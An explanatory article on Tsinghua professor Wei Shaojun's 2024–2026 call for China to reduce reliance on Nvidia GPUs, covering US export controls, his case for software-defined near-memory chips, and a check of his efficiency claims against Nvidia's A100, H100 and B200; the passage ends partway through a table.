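# Wei Shaojun's call for China to abandon Nvidia-style GPUs

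## Who Wei Shaojun is and what he said from 2024 to 2026

Wei Shaojun (魏少军) is a professor at Tsinghua University's School of Integrated Circuits in Beijing and a senior figure in China's semiconductor trade association. In September 2025 he called on China and the rest of Asia to stop relying on graphics processors from Nvidia, the American company whose chips are the standard hardware for artificial intelligence. Two months later he told a summit of chief executives that China should abandon the American technical approach.

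Wei's call combines two separate claims. The first is that China should stop buying Nvidia's chips, or at least buy fewer of them. The second is that Chinese companies should stop designing chips like Nvidia's. Wei has argued the second much more consistently than the first. China could act on either claim alone. It could ban Nvidia's chips and fill its data centres with domestic imitations, or it could keep importing Nvidia's chips for years while its engineers worked on a different kind of design.

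Wei is vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association (CSIA), the trade association of the country's chip companies, and chairman of its integrated-circuit design branch. Some English reports give his CSIA title as "vice president". The CSIA also runs IC China, an exhibition that dates back to 2003 according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The design branch covers firms that design chips and pay factories, known as foundries, to make them. Wei presents the branch's annual statistics.

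None of these posts gives him power over policy. Tom's Hardware's *Top China silicon figure calls on country to stop using Nvidia GPUs* calls him a "government adviser", while Asia Times says he "is not a government official". Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Beijing's policymaking, describes him as "highly influential with policymakers" in *Semiconductor industry veteran supports H200 chip imports* (2026). So when he says "China must", he is giving advice that officials and companies may or may not take.

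### The chips and the export controls

A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires repeating the same small calculation for millions of pixels. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and that work can be split up in much the same way, so GPUs became the main AI chips. A general-purpose GPU (GPGPU) is a GPU that its maker has opened to any parallel program. Wei also uses the term for Nvidia-style AI chips.

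Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a programming platform the company launched in 2006. Nvidia says the CUDA ecosystem includes more than five million developers and 40,000 companies. Much AI software depends on CUDA, so a rival needs more than a fast chip to compete.

An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip that does one narrow kind of work efficiently and is of little use for anything else. Domain-specific accelerators, such as Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend, are more flexible because programmers can reprogram them within one field, such as AI. Wei favours the software-defined chip, a grid of computing units that a compiler reconnects for each program.

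The performance these chips can reach depends partly on the process node, the generation of manufacturing technology used to make them. Nodes are named in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means denser circuits, which can do more calculation with the same area and power. Very few companies can manufacture at the smallest nodes. The most important is TSMC of Taiwan, but American rules largely bar Chinese AI chip designers from using its best production lines.

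The first of those rules came in October 2022, when the United States imposed sweeping controls on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Chinese customers could no longer buy chips such as Nvidia's A100, then a leading AI chip, according to the German broadcaster DW. Washington cited national security, including the worry that China's military would gain a technical advantage (DW, 2025). In 2023 it tightened the limits on how powerful exported processors could be. Nvidia responded at the end of that year with the H20, a cut-down model for the Chinese market with 15 to 30% of the performance of its flagship H100, according to figures cited by 德正 (2025), also of DW.

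The December 2024 round targeted China's ability to make its own chips. It covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three categories of design software, and put 140 Chinese companies on the Entity List, which generally bars them from doing business with American firms. These details come from The Star's *China must innovate in semiconductor design or fall behind the global market*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post report mainly about a speech Wei gave a few days later.

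### December 2024: "path dependence"

Wei delivered that speech, titled "China's chip design industry must strive for self-improvement", on 11 December 2024 in Shanghai, at the 30th ICCAD-Expo, the yearly exhibition of China's chip design industry. The trade site Laoyaoba put attendance at more than 6,000. His audience came from design firms, foundries and design software suppliers.

Wei spent most of the speech telling members of China's chip design industry how it was doing. Ji Xiaoting, a reporter for the trade newspaper China Electronics News (姬 (2024), in *中国芯片设计业要摈弃“路径依赖”*), recorded the numbers. Wei expected sales of 646.04 billion yuan for 2024, up 11.9% on the year before. Forecasters expected the world semiconductor market to grow by 19%, so for the first time in recent years Chinese chip design was growing more slowly than the global industry. Wei was also worried about the product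 mix. Chips for computing made up only about 10% of Chinese design sales, against 25% worldwide, and most of the rest went into communications equipment and consumer electronics. The companies sold mostly cheap chips. TrendForce's *China’s Chip Design Industry to Grow 12% in 2024* (2024) adds that the sales of the ten largest firms had fallen by 3.7%, and that about 88% of the country's 3,626 design companies had fewer than 100 employees.

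He then made five recommendations. Some were advice that the head of any trade body might give: companies should improve their products repeatedly instead of relying on favourable policy, develop their own design methods, and look for new applications in a home market of 1.4 billion people. As part of the advice on methods, he wanted designers to work more closely with foundries. In *Semiconductor design and manufacturing will merge again*, Guo (2024) quotes him praising "design technology co-optimization", the practice of adjusting a circuit and its manufacturing process together.

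The other two recommendations matter most for what he said later. Wei wanted China to develop chip designs that do not depend on advanced nodes, using new computer architectures and three-dimensional integration, which stacks chips on top of one another. He thought the present was a golden age for new architectures. He also wanted the industry to give up "path dependence" (路径依赖), the economists' term for sticking with a course because one is already on it. He acknowledged that the established path is a shortcut for a follower, but argued that unless China now resolved to build its own technical ecosystem, it would remain in the passive position of copying others' every step.

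Wei clearly had the American controls in mind. The Star quoted him as saying, "External advanced resources are now closed to China," and he added that Chinese designers had fewer manufacturing technologies open to them than before.

Wei names neither Nvidia nor the GPGPU in Ji's (姬) account of this speech, in the reports by Guo and the South China Morning Post, or in the English version in Geopolitechs' *Wei Shaojun*. Later summaries sometimes treat the speech as the start of his campaign against Nvidia, and its themes do lead there, but "path dependence" could just as well refer to American design software, foreign processor designs, or the habit of waiting for the next node.

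Wei's remarks at the show include one known mention of GPUs. Stewart Randall, a consultant who attended, wrote in TechNode (2024) that Wei had told Chinese companies to stop complaining about losing access to TSMC and asked whether they really thought they could create "a world-leading GPU" with that access. Randall was paraphrasing, so the exact words may not be Wei's. In this account, Wei treats a world-leading GPU as a goal that Chinese designers are not yet good enough to reach, and he does not tell them to pursue an alternative to the GPU.

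### September 2025: "lethal"

Wei made the explicit call nine months later, on 11 September 2025, at the third Asia Vision Forum, which the Chinese business publisher Caixin held in Singapore. Caixin describes the forum as a non-governmental platform for candid discussion of how geopolitics, technology and green energy affect business decisions in Asia. The setting probably explains why Wei addressed the region as well as China.

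Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that Wei urged China and other Asian countries to stop using Nvidia GPUs both for training AI models and for running them (inference). He said Asia was copying the American approach of building large language models on GPUs, and that this could become "lethal" if not corrected. He wanted the region to develop different algorithms as well as different hardware. He pointed to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, as evidence that good algorithms could partly make up for weaker chips. He also cited Beijing's discouragement of Nvidia's H20, which Washington had blocked in April 2025 and allowed again in July, as a sign that China was serious about independence. He conceded that China's semiconductor industry was still years behind those of the United States and Taiwan.

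Wei made both claims in Singapore, one about purchases and the other about design. He argued against using Nvidia's GPUs, and he also wanted a new class of processor, specific to large language models, to replace an architecture that began in graphics. He gave no concrete plan for such a chip there. The recommendation of "AI-specific ASICs" in the Tom's Hardware subheading seems to be the editors' gloss, and a misleading one, because Wei proposed a software-defined chip in November. Such a chip is reprogrammable, whereas an ASIC in the strict sense is not.

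It is harder to judge how firmly he called for a stop. Tom's Hardware quotes only the word "lethal" from his warning and paraphrases Bloomberg's account for the rest. Wei later turned his remarks into an essay, *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era*, which Caixin published on 1 November 2025. It opens with American efforts to hold back China's semiconductors and presents AI as the real prize of the conflict. Caixin's machine-generated digest of the essay mentions that China's large models depend heavily on American chips and that alternative chip technologies are a prospect, but it includes no demand for a boycott. The September speech is good evidence that Wei named Nvidia as the problem, but weaker evidence that he wanted purchases to end at once.

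### November 2025: the American route

Wei gave two speeches within a week in November. The first, on 20 November, was his annual report to ICCAD-Expo, which had moved to Chengdu. The Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 (2025) reported that he expected design sales to rise 29.4% to 835.73 billion yuan in 2025, and thought AI and electric cars could help the industry reach a trillion yuan by 2030. Yet the share of computing chips had fallen to 7.7%. That implies sales of about 64 billion yuan, no more than the year before despite the AI boom, though the association may count some AI processors in other categories. Either way, the weakness he had complained of in Shanghai remained.

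Five days later, on 25 November, he spoke at the Global CEO Leadership Summit on the development path of China's computing-chip makers. This speech is the most explicit statement of his position, and the newsletter Geopolitechs published an English text of it as *Top Chinese chip expert:domestic 14 nm logic and 18 nm DRAM processes*. In it, he said China must "decisively abandon the U.S. technological route, and reduce dependence on NVIDIA chips". The newsletter presents the text as a full translation, but it switches to the third person at one point ("He further pointed out"), which suggests that the Chinese original was a reporter's write-up and not a transcript. The text surely conveys Wei's meaning but may not give his exact words.

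Wei wanted China to abandon the technical route decisively but only to reduce its dependence on Nvidia's chips, wording that leaves room for some buying.

Wei placed Nvidia's H100 in the same class, the GPGPU, as a product of Iluvatar, a Chinese company. If the GPGPU is the American route, then Chinese firms that build GPGPUs are following it too, and replacing Nvidia with Iluvatar would change the supplier's nationality without satisfying Wei. He described global AI as having a "triple dependency" on Nvidia, through models, chip architecture and software ecosystem, and he proposed software-defined chips that sit close to their memory. Wei said such a chip could match a 4 nm Nvidia GPU even though Chinese factories would make it with much older technology.

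He sounded more pessimistic than he had in Singapore. He said that China had only about one-seventh of the computing power of the United States and that the period of "harmonious" coexistence between the two countries was over. He thought comprehensive competition was the most likely future and decoupling the worst case.

### January 2026: the H200 interview

Two weeks after that speech, on 8 December 2025, President Trump changed US policy and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. DW estimated that the H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chip, but it was far better than anything Nvidia had recently been free to sell there. According to *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20. On 6 January 2026 Nvidia's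 chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the last details of the export licence were nearly settled. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, asked Wei what he thought.

His answer was milder than his earlier use of "lethal" would suggest. He said that the reasonable flow of high-end computing resources helps AI research, that technology knows no borders, and that he welcomed any positive interaction that met both sides' regulations. These remarks were the basis for Trivium China's headline that he "supports" imports. Asia Times, working from the same interview, instead introduced him as a heavyweight who was warning companies against depending too much on foreign semiconductors.

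Each covers half of Wei's position, and the longer English text in Wallstreetcn's *Wei Shaojun from the China Semiconductor Industry Association talks about NVIDIA H200* (2026) shows how he combined the two. He asked whether the American "relaxation" was sincere or a trick to disrupt China's development and make it lower its guard, and he told the industry not to waver in pursuing domestic production. *美政府“放行”后,外媒议论英伟达H200在华销售前景*, a follow-up article by two Global Times reporters, 倪 and 文 (2026), repeated this warning in Chinese, so it is not an artefact of translation. Wei then said that imports, if "appropriately" introduced, could relieve some of the pressure of demand in certain uses in the short term, adding, "The introduction is to catch up better." He mentioned scientific research, healthcare and smart cities, but not the training of large language models, for which he had wanted a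 new kind of processor in September.

Taken literally, the September report that Wei wanted Asia to stop using Nvidia GPUs conflicts with his welcoming a shipment of them. His welcome fits the November wording much better, since a country can reduce its dependence on a supplier and still order from it. His comments on chip design don't conflict with the earlier call. He did not recommend in the interview that Chinese companies build chips like the H200, and he argued that competition with it would force them towards breakthroughs in architecture, packaging and programming tools. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's survey of the Chinese debate, describes a case for buying H200s to speed up AI and a case for refusing them to avoid dependence. Wei accepted buying them as a short-term expedient and refusing them as the long-term rule.

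His emphasis did shift in one respect. In Shanghai he had recommended designs that don't need advanced nodes, but in January he spoke of persisting with domestic production "in advanced processes", which is closer to competing in advanced chipmaking than to avoiding it. China can try both. He may also have been fitting his words to the political situation, because Beijing had not yet decided whether to let the H200 in, and outright support or rejection from so prominent an adviser would have been awkward. In May 2026 Nvidia still did not know whether it would sell the chip in China, according to Caixin's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026), although Huang had just accompanied Trump on a state visit there.

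### After the H200

In April Wei returned to the subject of architecture. DIGITIMES's *China seeks break from Nvidia CUDA grip in AI chips* introduced his remarks with the observation that generative AI is concentrating control of computing power in a narrow set of architectures and ecosystems. This repeats the triple dependence described in the November speech, with more emphasis on software.

In July, Levi Li (2026), another DIGITIMES reporter, wrote in *China's IC design boom nears CNY1 trillion* that the industry was already close to the trillion yuan Wei had forecast for 2030. The article, which carries Wei's photograph, contrasts that growth with gaps that AI was exposing in computing architecture, high-end talent and control of the ecosystem.

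## Why Wei says China should leave the GPU, and what he would build

Wei has spread his case against the GPU over several speeches, with most of it in the one he gave in November 2025. Assembled from them, the argument runs:

1. AI models, the GPGPU architecture and Nvidia's CUDA software grew up together, and each now holds the others in place. This is the "triple dependence".
2. A country that copies the design stays behind the country that sets it, and can lose its access at any time.
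3. China cannot make chips at 5 nm or below, so a Chinese copy of an Nvidia chip will be slower than the original or use more power.
4. China therefore needs a different architecture, one that gets more work out of older manufacturing.

The conclusion is about design, so it doesn't conflict with his welcome for the H200 as a stopgap.

To show the urgency, Wei puts China's computing power at one-seventh of America's. He calls data and algorithms the other two pillars of AI, and says China leads in data and the United States in algorithms. The Geopolitechs text of the speech gives no year or method for the one-seventh figure, which would change with the kinds of chip counted and the numerical precision assumed, so it is best read as an informed estimate. A shortage of that size doesn't favour one chip design over another, and it gives a country good reason to take whatever chips it can get,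 including Nvidia's.

### The triple dependence

Wei's first premise is that dependence on Nvidia reinforces itself. Researchers favour models that run fast on the chips they have, which are mostly Nvidia's. Nvidia designs its next chip around those models, and programmers write their tools for the chip with the most users. Anyone who wants to leave Nvidia has to change the models, chips and tools at once. Flanders-China's *China using “chip stacking” to reach performance of embargoed Nvidia GPUs* quotes Wei as saying that AI development worldwide is "deeply bound" to Nvidia's architecture and to CUDA.

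The evidence for the software part is good. *AI 인프라 경쟁에서 소프트웨어의 구조적 역할*, a 2026 study by 강 and 안 at South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, puts Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU revenue at about 86%. It also reports that the throughput of the same H100 chip can differ more than threefold depending on how well programmers have optimised the software. A rival chip that matches the H100's specifications could therefore do less than a third of the useful work if its software is poorly optimised.

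In September Wei also criticised GPUs for their origins in graphics, which is a weak argument. Tom's Hardware pointed out in its report of the speech that Nvidia has added Tensor Cores, circuits dedicated to the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, and that its Blackwell data-centre chips now have almost nothing to do with graphics. A stronger criticism would be that GPUs use too much energy moving data and instructions, and Wei makes a version of it in his academic writing.

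Google is the clearest exception to the lock-in. It trains its Gemini models, which are among the leading models, on its own TPUs without CUDA, using the JAX programming library and the XLA compiler. But 강 and 안 classify Google's system as another lock-in, because a developer who chooses its software also chooses its hardware. Google could escape Nvidia's platform because it designed the chip, wrote the compiler, built the data centres and employed the people who developed the models, so it could change every part of the loop together. A start-up that only sells chips can't do that. The TPU is a domain-specific accelerator, so its success is evidence that a company can leave the GPU, but not that it should switch to the kind of chip Wei prefers.

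In 2025, Li Guojie, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, differed from Wei in his diagnosis of Nvidia's dominance. Jiang's *Top scientist urges China to develop alternative to Nvidia’s CUDA software* reported that Li thought accelerators from Huawei, Hygon and Cambricon were already comparable to Nvidia's in hardware, but that China lacked an equivalent of CUDA. DeepSeek had affected the CUDA ecosystem without completely bypassing it, and he likened the remaining task to replacing Windows and Intel, or Android and Arm.

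If Li Guojie is right, a new architecture changes the hardware, which is the part of the loop that least needs changing. His view of the hardware looks generous, since a Chinese chip can match Nvidia's specification while its maker produces far fewer of them, and Wei conceded in Singapore that Chinese chipmaking was years behind. Li Guojie's view of the software has support within the industry. The Chinese white paper *国产 AI 芯片软件生态白皮书* says users used to ask whether domestic chips exist and now ask whether they are any good, by which it mainly means whether they have mature software that works smoothly with PyTorch, the standard framework for building neural networks.

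### Copying and the 5 nm limit

"We have to forge a path of our own," Wei said in July 2026, ruling out "passively catching up within a framework set by others" (Chen, 2026, *Nvidia's future challenger?*). His second premise combines the risk of staying behind with the risk of being cut off, which have different solutions. Domestic production protects a country from being cut off, whatever the chip's architecture. Washington can stop the sale of an Nvidia chip, but it can't recall a GPGPU that a Chinese company designed and a Chinese factory made. It could, however, cut off a wholly original Chinese design if TSMC manufactured it.

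Copying does create a problem in software, because a chip that imitates CUDA has to follow every change Nvidia makes to it, on Nvidia's schedule. This is a better reason for Wei's second premise than the threat of an embargo.

The 5 nm limit is real, but American controls also cover much less advanced processes. Flanders-China notes that they apply to the production of logic chips at 14 nm and below, and of DRAM, the usual kind of main memory, at 18 nm and below. Wei proposes to combine 14 nm logic with 18 nm DRAM, so his design would spare China the most advanced manufacturing but still fall under the controls.

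Wei's step from the third premise to the fourth also needs the unstated assumption that his rivals will not adopt the better architecture too. An efficient design made at 14 nm might catch up with a GPU made at 4 nm, but American companies can order the same design from TSMC at 4 nm, which would put them ahead again.

### How a software-defined chip works

A GPU works through a stream of instructions. The hardware fetches and decodes each one, picks a group of threads that is ready to run, reads their numbers from nearby storage, calculates, and writes the results back. Nvidia's chips spread this overhead across 32 threads by applying each instruction to all of them at once.

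A software-defined chip moves most of that organising to the period before the program runs:

1. The compiler turns the program into a graph of operations and of the data that pass between them.
2. It assigns each operation to a unit on the grid.
3. It chooses the wires along which each result will travel and, in a strictly timed design, the clock cycle in which it will arrive.
4. It writes these decisions into a configuration, which the chip loads.
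5. Data then stream through the grid while each unit repeats its own operation. For a different calculation, the chip loads a different configuration.

Engineers call such a grid a coarse-grained reconfigurable architecture (CGRA). *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (2024) places it between the ASIC, which is more efficient, and the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is more flexible. An FPGA lets its user rewire individual logic gates, but Wei writes in *Reconfigurable computing* (Journal of Semiconductors, 2020) that 95% of its logic goes into defining the circuit instead of computing, so a chip of ten million gates can hold a circuit of only several hundred thousand. The units of a CGRA are whole adders and multipliers, which need far fewer settings.

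A small example is the dot product of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8). One multiplies the numbers in pairs and adds up the results: 1×5 + 2×6 + 3×7 + 4×8 = 70. Multiplying big tables of numbers means doing this many times over, with much longer lists. Suppose a 2-by-2 grid in which each unit can multiply two numbers and add a third in one cycle. The compiler sends the running total clockwise:

| Cycle | Unit | Calculation | Running total |
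|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top left | 1×5 | 5 |
| 2 | Top right | 5 + 2×6 | 17 |
| 3 | Bottom right | 17 + 3×7 | 38 |
| 4 | Bottom left | 38 + 4×8 | 70 |

The compiler must time the inputs so that the 2 and the 6 reach the top-right unit in cycle 2, the 3 and the 7 reach the next unit in cycle 3, and so on. No unit fetches an instruction, and the running total never goes back to memory. The first dot product takes four cycles. But the top-left unit is free after cycle 1 and can start on another pair of lists, so once the grid is full, it delivers a dot product every cycle.

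Ordinary grids perform worse than this. According to *A 420 GOPS/W CGRA with a Configurable MAC and Dynamic Truncation* (Chong, Harish and colleagues, 2026), a typical CGRA takes two cycles to multiply and add. If multiplying and adding are separate operations, the example contains seven operations (four multiplications and three additions), so four units need at least two cycles for each answer. The Singapore-based team built a unit that does both in one cycle, and reports 420.6 billion operations per second per watt at 40 nm. The team's chip runs at 21 MHz, around a hundredth of the clock speed of a data-centre GPU, and is intended for small devices.

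Nvidia's GPUs already make part of the same saving. Their first Tensor Cores, from 2017, multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices in a single operation, equivalent to sixteen four-term dot products. When a program consists mostly of matrix multiplication, the GPU has little instruction overhead per sum, so a software-defined chip has to gain its advantage mainly by moving less data.

Wei gives figures for that in the 2020 article. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, needs 724 million multiply-and-add steps. If no data are reused, each step needs four memory accesses, three to read numbers and one to write the result, which makes nearly 3 billion in total. Fetching a number from DRAM can take up to 200 times as much energy as the arithmetic, so in the worst case memory would use about 800 times as much energy as the calculation. Practical chips, including GPUs, avoid this by keeping data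 nearby and reusing them. For instance, a chip can keep the network's weights in place while other data stream past, or it can keep the running totals in place. An ASIC supports a specialised pattern of reuse, whereas a reconfigurable chip can switch to the pattern that suits each network.

The 2020 article confirms that "AI-specific ASICs" was the wrong label for Wei's proposal, because it contrasts reconfigurable chips with ASICs on this point. It adds that a chip with several uses can spread its one-off design cost over more customers. *摆脱制程依赖！东方算芯3D AI芯片DF1000首次展出* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, likewise presents the first product of this kind from Wei's own company as more flexible than both GPUs and ASICs. The confusion probably arises because journalists often use "ASIC" for any AI chip that isn't a GPU, including the TPU.

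Flexibility was a stronger selling point when Wei wrote that each neural network suits only one application. In November 2025 he still argued that no single algorithm covers every use, citing LeNet, AlexNet and LRCN, networks for handwriting, images and video that are all at least ten years old. Large language models now write, program and interpret pictures with broadly one type of network, the transformer, so a chip that only runs transformers well has an enormous market. Wei could answer that the details of transformers keep changing and that a reconfigurable chip can adapt to them, but a GPU can also adapt with new software.

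### The costs of fixing the route in advance

Compilation is the first difficulty. Four operations can be placed on four units in 24 ways, but sixteen operations can be placed on sixteen units in about 21 trillion ways. The compiler must also choose the wires. Practical compilers search only a small part of these possibilities and can miss good solutions.

The wires themselves use a lot of power and chip area. *Enhancing CGRA Efficiency Through Aligned Compute and Communication Provisioning* (Juneja and Yin, 2024) describes a design that groups operations that often occur together and routes their data jointly. It used 43% less power and 46% less area than a conventional high-performance grid, with no loss of performance. This suggests that ordinary grids devote much of their silicon to connections that programs seldom need.

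Branches cause a different problem. If a program treats positive and negative numbers differently, the compiler can't determine in advance which route the data will need. It can lay out both and discard one result, which wastes units, or have the chip load a new configuration, which takes time. *STRELA* (2024) describes a small grid with special hardware for conditions and irregular loops, though larger programs still need several configurations. Using several can still be efficient. The grid reached 116 billion operations per second per watt on programs with several configurations, compared with 73 billion on programs with one.

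Irregular data cause similar trouble in large language models. Many are "mixtures of experts", which send each piece of text to a few of their many sub-networks, chosen only when the text arrives. DeepSeek, whose algorithms Wei praises, builds its models this way. Data can also be irregular because they contain many zeros. By Wei's figures, between 19% and 63% of the intermediate values in AlexNet are zero. A chip could save energy by skipping them, but only with complex control logic.

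Accounts differ on whether Wei's approach leaves some of the timing to the hardware. Zuhair's *China’s ‘New Way’ of Breaking Into NVIDIA’s CUDA Moat* describes a compiler that tracks every movement of data down to the clock cycle. JiWei's *破局算力桎梏、架构换道超车* (2026), a promotional article about the chip from Wei's company, describes fully asynchronous execution, which normally means that a unit starts whenever its data arrive. Asynchronous execution handles irregular work better, but it needs some of the control circuitry that a fixed schedule makes unnecessary.

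### Whether a new architecture escapes the software problem

Zuhair presents the software-defined chip as a way to avoid CUDA, because the compiler produces a configuration for the grid and developers need no CUDA layer. This is right in a narrow sense, since the chip doesn't have to imitate Nvidia's instructions and a developer who writes only in PyTorch may never notice what is underneath.

The chip still needs all the software between PyTorch and the grid. 快科技's *全球首款！国产3D AI芯片发布* (2026) lists what Wei's company is building: a compiler, a runtime, a library of standard operations, another for communication between chips, a framework for training across many machines, and a set of programming tools. The company says these work with the mainstream frameworks. Nvidia and its users have spent two decades on the equivalents. Wei's engineers must also make their compiler do the scheduling that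 a GPU does in hardware, so the new architecture adds to the software work, at least in its first years.

The record of other newcomers is discouraging. In *Why do HW companies struggle to build AI software?*, Lattner (2025) writes that dozens of AI chip architectures and billions of dollars have been tried over more than a decade, and that Nvidia still dominates because of CUDA. Lattner's company, Modular, sells an alternative to CUDA and benefits if chip firms struggle to build their own software, but Google's TPU is the only clear exception. Given the threefold spread that 강 and 안 report for the H100, a young compiler could easily lose more performance than a better architecture gains.

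Wei seems to accept this. Zuhair quotes him as saying that domestic technology "must still be used" even if it is "not good enough at the start". This is a reasonable way to improve a compiler, since programmers find its faults by using it, but the first buyers have to put up with faults that are fixed for later ones.

### The Tsinghua research and Wei's company

Wei's group at Tsinghua began working on reconfigurable computing in 2006, the year Nvidia launched CUDA. According to JiWei, it spent the first decade on fundamentals such as the speed of reconfiguration and the compiler. It then spun off a company, Tsingmicro, which mass-produces reconfigurable chips for small devices, and developed ReDCIM, a 28 nm research chip for cloud computing. At the International Solid-State Circuits Conference in 2022, the group reported that ReDCIM achieved 29.2 TFLOPS per watt in BF16, a 16-bit number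 format common in AI training. That result doesn't isolate the contribution of the reconfigurable design, because ReDCIM also does much of its arithmetic inside the memory. A small test chip also avoids most of the overheads of a data-centre processor.

Wei was promoting the idea well before he attacked Nvidia by name. Liang and Lin reported in *Leading Chinese scholar Wei Shaojun proposes new chip architecture for AI applications* that he told an Intel academic summit in 2023 that the application should define the software and the software should then define the chip. Outside China, the Belgian research institute imec describes a similar plan, called "software-defined silicon", in *Reconfigurable compute*.

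Wei now also has a financial interest in China leaving the GPU. He is the founder, chairman and chief executive of Dongfang Suanxin, a Shanghai company that develops software-defined chips with memory stacked close to the computing units. *New AI chip to boost computing hardware* (China Daily, 2026) dates the company's founding to 20 May 2024, nearly seven months before the "path dependence" speech. *Chinese AI chip start-up bets on 3D stacking to bypass US controls* (Cao, 2026) reports that it first communicated publicly in July 2026, and *Tsinghua chip veteran’s US$1.8bn 3D AI chip startup targets China’s GPU gap* (DIGITIMES, 2026) gives its valuation as 12.2 billion yuan. When Wei told China in 2025 to leave the American route, he was recommending the kind of chip his company was preparing to sell. His views are much older than the company, so his stake in it doesn't explain them, but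 it is a reason to want independent tests of his performance claims.

### SambaNova and Groq

The best-known commercial chips similar to Wei's design are American. Zuhair describes SambaNova's "reconfigurable dataflow unit" and Groq's "language processing unit" as complements to the GPU for specific workloads. SambaNova's chip is a reconfigurable grid much like the one Wei proposes. Groq's chip does execute instructions, but its compiler decides beforehand exactly when and where each one runs.

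In December 2025 Groq announced that Nvidia had licensed its technology for running trained models on a non-exclusive basis, and that Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other staff would join Nvidia. Groq remained a separate company. The deal suggests that Wei is right about the value of planning data movements in advance, at least for running models. It also makes it less likely that a different architecture will give China the advantage over Nvidia he hopes for, because Nvidia can use the same ideas and have TSMC make the chips.

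## Whether older manufacturing could match Nvidia: the figures checked

Wei's November 2025 design joins a 14 nm logic chip, which does the calculating, face to face with 18 nm DRAM. He claimed that the combination could perform as well as Nvidia's 4 nm GPUs. The older process puts the design at a disadvantage in arithmetic, but Wei expects to make up for this by shortening the distance data travels between memory and logic.

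### Near-memory computing and hybrid bonding

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in memory, and the chip has to fetch them to use them. Sending a bit along a wire uses energy, and a longer wire uses more. Fetching the weights also takes time, mainly because only so many wires fit between two chips. When the wires can't deliver data fast enough, the arithmetic circuits sit idle, a problem engineers call the memory wall.

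Nvidia eases the problem with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM beside the processor, connected to it by thousands of fine wires. Wei would put the memory directly against the logic by hybrid bonding, which fuses the copper contacts of two chips without solder. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contacts can be 3 micrometres apart, or about 110,000 per square millimetre, and that a memory access uses 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, 77 to 83% less than with HBM.

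English accounts of the speech call this design either "processing-in-memory" (the Geopolitechs translation) or "near-memory computing" (Flanders-China). Both names refer to the same stack, since the translation explains its term as joining memory and logic through 3D hybrid bonding. "Near-memory" is more accurate because the arithmetic stays on the logic chip. In processing-in-memory, strictly defined, the memory circuits do some of the arithmetic themselves, as in the Tsinghua group's ReDCIM chip.

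### What Wei's numbers imply

Wei claimed 120 TFLOPS and 2 TFLOPS per watt for a single chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs*. He also claimed that a computing centre capable of 10²¹ operations per second would use 85% less energy than "traditional architectures" and cost 57% as much. He didn't state the numerical precision or show a benchmark. Tom's Hardware's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* reports that he preferred to "leave some suspense", and he did not confirm that a working chip existed.

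Wei did not publish the following sums, which only combine his figures:

- 120 TFLOPS ÷ 2 TFLOPS per watt = 60 W per chip.
- 10²¹ ÷ (120 × 10¹²) = about 8.3 million chips.
- 8.3 million × 60 W = 500 MW for the chips alone.
- If 500 MW is 85% less than the alternative, the alternative uses about 3,300 MW, which is 0.3 TFLOPS per watt.

The design relies heavily on bonding to stay within 60 W. Tom's Hardware guesses that Wei had in mind a memory bandwidth of about 2.5 terabytes per second (TB/s), which AMD achieves with a bonded cache chip. Based on Li and colleagues' energy figures, moving that much data would take 13 to 18 W in a bonded stack and about 77 W with HBM, which is more than the whole chip is supposed to use.

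### Efficiency per watt

Whether 2 TFLOPS per watt is good depends on the precision of the numbers. Multipliers for shorter numbers are smaller, so a chip's speed roughly doubles each time the numbers halve in length. Nvidia (2021) rates its A100 at 312 TFLOPS for 16-bit numbers, at up to 400 W. It advertises 1,979 TFLOPS at 700 W for the H100, but that rating assumes sparsity, a technique that skips zeros in suitably prepared models. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* gives half that rating without sparsity. Nvidia's data sheet for a board of eight B200s also assumes sparsity. Halving that rating gives 2,250 TFLOPS per chip at 1,000 W, matching the figure in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*.

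Dividing the ratings without sparsity by maximum power gives these efficiencies, in trillions of operations per second per watt:

| Precision | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 (Nvidia's shortened 32-bit format) | 0.39 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| 16-bit | 0.78 | 1.41 | 2.25 |
| 8-bit | 1.56 | 2.83 | 4.50 |
| 4-bit floating point | not offered | not offered | 9.00 |

Tom's Hardware compared Wei's 2 TFLOPS per watt with 8.33 for the B200, which makes his chip look about a quarter as efficient. The B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers on a faster version of the chip, rated at 10,000 TFLOPS and 1,200 W. Lockwood's reference notes on the hardware list both this version and a 1,000 W one. At 16 bits, the faster version would deliver about 2.1 TFLOPS per watt and the 1,000 W version 2.25, so Wei's chip would trail them by only 4 to 11%. It would beat the H100, which TSMC also makes on a 4 nm-class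 process, by about 40%.

But if Wei meant 8-bit arithmetic, his chip would be less efficient than either. He most likely meant 16-bit, because his company rates its first data-centre chip, the DF1000, that way. TrendForce's *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026) gives the DF1000's claimed speed as 520 TFLOPS in the 16-bit BF16 format.

### Speed per chip, and the cost of a centre

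Even on that reading, parity per watt doesn't mean parity per chip. A centre of 10²¹ operations per second at 16 bits would need:

| Chip | TFLOPS per chip | Number of chips | Power of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei's November design | 120 | 8.3 million | 500 MW |
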